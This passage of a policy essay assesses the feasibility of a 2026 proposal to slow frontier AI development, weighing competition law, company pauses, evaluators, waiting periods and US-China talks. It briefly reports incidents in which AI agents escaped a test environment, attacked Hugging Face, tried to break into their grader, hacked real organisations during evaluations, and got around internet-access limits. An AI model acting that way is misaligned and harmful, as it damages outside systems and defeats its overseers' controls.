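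AI developers could also use an agreement to keep out newcomers. Suppose meeting a common standard costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 25% for one that earns $200 million. Hawley fears that leading companies would use an exemption to stifle competition. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China Daily has an obvious national interest in criticising the proposal, but the essay did aim to preserve America's lead over China.

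Developers spend enormous sums competing with one another, so an agreement to slow down would save them money whether or not it made anyone safer. We therefore could not tell from their profits whether the agreement was a cartel.

The details of a limit can show whether it protects the leading company. Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 on a capability index and a newcomer's scores 151. If nobody may exceed 164 this year, the newcomer can gain 13 points and draw level. If nobody may gain more than 4 points a year, the newcomer can reach only 155, and the leader can keep its 9-point advantage. Both rules hold the frontier at 164, but the second also protects the leader. Supporters of a slowdown who want to answer the charge of self-interest should therefore prefer a ceiling to a limit on each company's growth. A ceiling would give the leaders less reason to sign, though, so a regulator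 may have to impose it.

Felstead's conditions would also help to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. A pause that begins when an outside evaluator finds a specified danger, and ends on a fixed date unless a public authority renews it, gives companies few opportunities for abuse. The companies could agree not to discuss prices or customers, and to admit newcomers on equal terms. The Law Reform Institute's draft would also let the authorities seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow.

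These conditions work best for a short pause after a failed test. A general slowdown has no such trigger, could last for years, and would require someone to keep judging whether safety work had caught up. If the developers made that judgement themselves, outsiders would have little way of telling whether the slowdown was still needed for safety or just suited the developers.

### How hard is the constraint?

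Legal risk is a soft constraint in Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's sense because it makes success less likely but not impossible. Executives can sign an illegal agreement, and Congress can change the law. But legal risk can still make an agreement infeasible. With the invented figures used earlier, if five developers all tried to keep to a slowdown, they would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. An independent 30 per cent chance that a court would stop the slowdown would reduce that to 41 per cent, which is below Stemplowska's provisional threshold.

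Competition law can also hinder collective action before any judge is involved, if lawyers stop executives from discussing the pace of AI development with rivals. *Buist* may have this effect even if the plaintiffs lose, because executives now know their lawyers will have to defend any public reply to a rival's proposal.

Competition law constrains some parts of a safety policy much less than others. Each developer can, on its own, admit evaluators, publish its rate of progress and name the person with the authority to stop a training run. It can also join its rivals in asking for a law. But a careful developer would want the government's protection before promising to go slower if the others do, so any estimate of that promise's feasibility should include the chance of getting the protection.

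## A worked assessment of the 2026 proposal to slow frontier development

Amodei's September 2026 proposal is specific enough to assess with all six tests. Some of the answers can already be checked against what developers and governments have done since.

### From the July attack to the November essays

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI model, escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, and the agents also tried to break into the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. He later suggested that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

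On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wanted tools that would make a slowdown possible if one became necessary, but did not yet want a slowdown itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI likewise said in its endorsement, quoted by thezvi, that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

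Less than seven weeks later, in an essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that the time had come to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. Now, he argued, "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

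He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes Altman's agreement that "we need to pace the frontier" and his promise to admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was right but the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Of these three, only Altman promised to do anything, and he promised only to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Why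 AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan.

Others objected. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump rejected new guardrails within days of the essay's publication, and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. China's state newspaper China Daily drew its comparison with a club that writes its own membership rules. But on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

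On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would include a speed limit. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a different proposal a few hours later. By then, eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

### What the developers' own pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work during these months without waiting for anyone else. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

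| Start | Developer | What stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the former; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations |
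| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
| November | Anthropic | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

The claim that no developer can slow down alone could mean that a developer cannot slow its own work, or that it cannot slow the industry's. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw this distinction when they write that each company can slow its own pace, but "None can slow the others." The pauses show that a developer can slow its own work, at least for weeks. OpenAI paused in September despite what it calls a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

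The three pauses in August and September all followed incidents, so they are weak evidence that a developer would stop for longer or in calmer times. A company whose agents have been breaking into other people's computers has good reasons to stop even if its rivals continue, including the risk of lawsuits and of a worse attack. It might not stop work on a model that seemed to behave well.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence in that respect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph explaining it. He says Anthropic wanted time to better protect the next model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He adds that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

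Critics doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. It still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a 26 October filing, where a false statement could be illegal. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

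The delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes them back by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario is the source of Gan's 75 per cent. His estimate is compatible with Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot, because a company can lose weeks on its next product while its researchers keep finding better methods. Anthropic has not stopped its smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

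Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for waiting. It had joined the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, it suggests that investors can tolerate a six-week delay, which is some evidence against the view that they would never let a developer slow down.

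Other developers responded to Anthropic on 30 November with proposals and endorsements but no delays of their own. This doesn't yet show that they will exploit its restraint, because a follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium also keeps developing until it catches up with the leader.

### Embedded evaluators

The verdicts below are judgements and cover the twelve months to December 2027. They assume the present law and administration stay in place unless otherwise stated. By Stemplowska's provisional threshold, a step counts as feasible if the agents who must take it would more likely than not succeed if they tried.

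A developer can admit evaluators whatever its rivals do. Holland & Knight confirms that this step does not require competitors to coordinate, so competition law is hardly an obstacle. Each developer that takes part makes the industry a little safer, but an agreement on pace would need evaluators at every company that signed it.

Developers may also gain by admitting evaluators. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tries to spread the practice by asking them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in it. Zvi likes this but suspects that some candidates mention the practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it attracts candidates. Even so, a company that admits evaluators gives up little revenue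 and may hire better people.

The incentive weakens as the evaluators ask to see more. A developer can announce that it has embedded evaluators while keeping them away from its most valuable research, and most job candidates would not notice. Zvi thinks access at both Anthropic and OpenAI already falls short, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Nobody has the authority to define adequate access or to tell a company that it provides too little. Embedding evaluators is feasible, and two companies have begun doing it, but their access may be too shallow to verify a limit on pace.

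### Coordination on pace

Holland & Knight list several things that developers could agree to limit, including the computing power they use for training and the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints where, for example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. Each limit or checkpoint needs a shared measure and somebody to apply it.

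Amodei's November essay contains a much simpler rule. A developer that has trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on its own.

Like a fixed yearly ceiling, this rule makes the second step a joint action, because each developer only has to know when it finished its own model. Somebody still has to define "significantly more capable", and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait.

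A waiting period slows a developer more the longer it lasts and the more the new model would speed up research. Suppose the new model would make research *m* times as fast as the old one did, and the developer has to wait *w* days before using it. The work done during the wait would have taken *w*/*m* days with the new model, so each wait delays the developer by *w*(1 − 1/*m*) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
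|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old speed | 1 day | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 60 days |

The rule has little effect while AI contributes little to research. It slows developers most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears. Nobody has to measure a developer's rate of progress to apply the rule.

Lifland has modelled the rule in more detail. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait that lasted throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The uncertainty is large, but by these estimates Anthropic's 14-day rule could matter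 more than its six-week delay, which got more press coverage.

OpenAI prefers thresholds. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the plan does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The plan therefore depends on a coordinating body much more than a waiting period does, and no such body exists.

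Both plans have to deal with developers outside them. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the Chinese developers keep their usual speed, an American slowdown can delay the first dangerous model by at most those 6 to 12 months, whereas Amodei hoped for a year or two.

He wants to lengthen the lead as well as use it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, they would also slow down when the Americans did, so the delay could be longer.

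It is still unclear whether developers would gain by holding back together. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The complaint may be sincere, as it would be in an assurance game, where each company prefers to hold back if the others do. But a company that meant to race anyway could use the same complaint as an excuse.

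Better evidence comes from inside the companies, where many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, Ya Libnan reports. If they are right, a developer gains less by being first to build such a model, because it cannot sell the model. But it could still use the model for research, so the advantage of being first would remain unless a rule like the waiting period removed it.

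Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer was waiting. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which projects count. Embedded evaluators with access to the research itself could review those decisions, so this part of the plan relies on their having that access.

A voluntary agreement on a common pace looks infeasible in the next twelve months. Competition law is the main obstacle, because a promise to slow down if the others do is the kind of agreement the subscribers are challenging in their lawsuit. Even with a waiver, the companies would have no body to set the pace. But any company willing to accept the delay can adopt a waiting period by itself.

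### Cooperation between governments

The third step requires only two governments, the United States and China, because nearly all the frontier developers are in those countries. Each would have to restrain its own companies and be able to tell whether the other was doing the same. The two governments would therefore have to coordinate any limit on pace, and the new dialogue could become their means of doing so.

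So far the dialogue mostly gives the two sides a way to talk. A channel for reporting incidents is useful because each side could warn the other about escaped agents without giving up its own progress. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification methods. Those tasks also seem feasible within a year because they don't commit either side to slowing down.

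Other governments may help to keep the subject under discussion. Hassabis has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Governments can easily accept that principle, but inspectors could not check compliance until somebody defined "control".

The incentives are harder to judge. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, both could prefer pacing when they believe the danger is great, but each would need to see the other's progress quickly. Neither government has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its AI companies.

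Amodei also wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and these goals are in tension. The controls may give American developers more time, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to suspect that a slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead. The United States might instead use the controls to bargain, by offering to relax them in return for inspections.

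Lifland would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Pausing first would make the American offer more believable, but it would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree.

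Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei himself considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. A binding limit on the pace of development within twelve months looks infeasible, mainly because the two governments have no verification method that both accept.

### The results side by side

The last row of the table and the choice of weakest link above it are the most open to dispute. For instance, someone who expects the administration to change its mind should be more optimistic about a limit on pace.

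| | Embedded evaluators | Industry coordination on pace | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Joint | Joint for a fixed waiting period; uncoordinated for a common pace that somebody has to revise | Coordinated if the dialogue becomes a working mechanism |
| Necessary members | Each developer for itself; all parties to any pact | Every developer close enough to overtake, including Chinese ones after 6 to 12 months | The American and Chinese governments |
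| Incentives | Favourable for limited access, weaker for full access | Unclear, and they depend on how great each developer thinks the danger is | Unclear, with military as well as commercial rivalry |
| Visibility | Easy to see that evaluators are present, hard to see what they are shown | Poor without deep access | Very poor, apart from large data centres |
| Coordinating body | Evaluators exist, but nobody sets a standard for access | None that can set a pace | A dialogue without powers |
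| Law | Little difficulty | Serious risk for an agreement, little for independent action | Each government would need powers over its own developers |
| Weakest link (judgement) | Depth of access | Competition law | Verification |
| Verdict to December 2027 (judgement) | Feasible, and partly under way | Infeasible as a voluntary agreement; separate waiting periods are feasible | Feasible for warnings and preparation, infeasible for binding limits |

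The feasibility of the first two steps also depends on who attempts them. Anthropic can admit evaluators to its own offices, but getting every American developer to accept deep access would require either a law or the agreement of Zuckerberg and Musk.

### Acting alone, forming a club or passing a law

The same slowdown could come from one developer acting alone, a club of willing developers, or a law that binds them all. In each case, the delay can be no longer than the participants' lead over the fastest developer left out.

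| Route | Who has to act | Longest delay to the first dangerous model | Where the main difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | Its executives and board | Its lead over the next developer | Keeping going, and proving that it has really slowed |
| A club of the willing | Every member, and probably officials who can grant legal protection | The club's lead over the fastest outsider | Competition law and the developers that refuse to join |
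| An American law | Congress, the president and an agency | The American lead over the fastest foreign developer | Winning votes, then dealing with other states |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading developer is two months ahead of the next one, four months ahead of the fastest company that would refuse to join a club, and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Acting alone, the leader can delay the first dangerous model by up to two months. The club can delay it by up to four months, and an American law by up to nine. The delay would be longer still if the American and Chinese governments both restrained their developers, since no developer close to the frontier would be unrestrained.

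A developer can act alone without anyone's permission. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later said the delay had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The delay was longer than any pause in the earlier table, although it applied to the model's release and not to the underlying research.

One company's restraint could also affect its rivals in ways the table leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm can pause alone and still benefit from its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. And a company that tries a 14-day wait will learn where the definitions fail, so others can avoid the same mistakes.

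But a company that slows down alone gradually loses the position that makes its example influential. Amodei accepts that good practices spread more when the leading company adopts them, and also that a company's being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic waited long enough to fall to third place, fewer engineers and customers would care about its practices.

A club can last longer because its members don't have to fear one another, but it moves the hardest negotiation into an area where company lawyers object. OpenAI's proposal is closest to a club, since it relies on agreement among developers and gives governments no specific role.

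A law does not need every developer's consent. Amodei, quoted in Ya Libnan, now argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." His outline would also let the government block a model's training or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

The law depends on several hundred legislators instead of five chief executives. An ordinary bill needs a majority of the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. It does not need unanimity, so Meta can lobby against the bill but cannot veto it, whereas a single refusal can ruin a voluntary pact. The president can veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so he becomes the most important member of the coalition.

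David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make small custom models cannot. A rule that covered only significantly more capable frontier models would avoid most of that problem. But it would leave out smaller models that people can download and adapt, which some safety advocates also consider dangerous.

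States could act without Congress. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California, so its legislature could impose a waiting period on most of the leading developers. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, but Congress could instead override California's rule.

Even a perfect American law would leave out Chinese developers. The United States would then have to persuade China to pass a similar law, restrict its access to chips, or accept a delay no longer than the American lead. Companies that ask for a law are therefore moving the coordination problem to governments, which have more ways to reward and punish one another.

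### The case that the proposal is infeasible

A sceptic can argue against the proposal largely by citing supporters of a slowdown. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same risk limits pacing, which uses up the American lead more slowly than a halt would but does not extend it.

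The time they gain may also be too short. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He thinks only an international agreement could achieve this, but Amodei doubts that governments will reach the stronger kinds of agreement.

Progress at home has been poor as well. The president opposes new limits, Meta sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and competition law discourages the other developers from agreeing among themselves. The companies have made no promise to slow down that a rival could enforce. The steps they have taken by themselves have lasted weeks or have delayed products more than research. They also have new shareholders and enormous bills for computing power, so their leaders may find it easier to call for a law they don't expect to pass than to make a sacrifice now.

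### The case that it is feasible

A supporter would answer that Amodei has asked for much less than a halt. A waiting period tells each developer exactly what to do, and Anthropic has shown that a company can start one without consulting its rivals. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and their leaders know one another. Several have said publicly that they want a slower pace, and two of the companies have stopped valuable work when they thought it unsafe.

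Nearly every obstacle is a soft constraint. Congress can change competition law, companies can give evaluators more access, and the president can change his mind. Opinions have already moved quickly. In July, OpenAI thought the world would eventually need pacing, and by mid-September its chief executive thought the time had come. The United States and China have begun a dialogue that could prepare for inspections.

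The supporter also doesn't need to assume that companies are generous. If the danger is as great as many of their employees believe, developers gain by slowing down as long as the others do too, and a law would protect them from any that kept going. Even a six-month delay would give researchers time to study today's models before anyone built much more dangerous ones.

### The premises in dispute

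The two sides disagree first about how much time a slowdown must gain to be useful. If every extra month of safety research reduces the risk, an American slowdown is worth having even though it can't last. But if the research needs many years and achieves little until it is finished, a delay of a few months only postpones the danger. Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down, but they answer this question quite differently, so a person could accept all of Amodei's proposals and still think they don't solve the problem.

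The sceptic and the supporter also disagree about what could change. The sceptic takes the administration's views and current law as given, which is reasonable for a company deciding what it can do next month. The supporter assumes both could change, perhaps after another serious incident. A campaigner deciding whether to spend several years working on a law should probably make the supporter's assumption, because the next president and Congress may think differently.

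The hardest premise to settle from developers' statements is how they would act if their rivals really held back, but their behaviour in 2027 should provide some evidence. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If it does so while its rivals carry on, it will show that at least one developer gives safety more weight than its place in the race. If OpenAI or Google drew level with Anthropic and then adopted a waiting period that an evaluator could verify, sceptics would have to explain why a company that gains by racing had chosen to wait.
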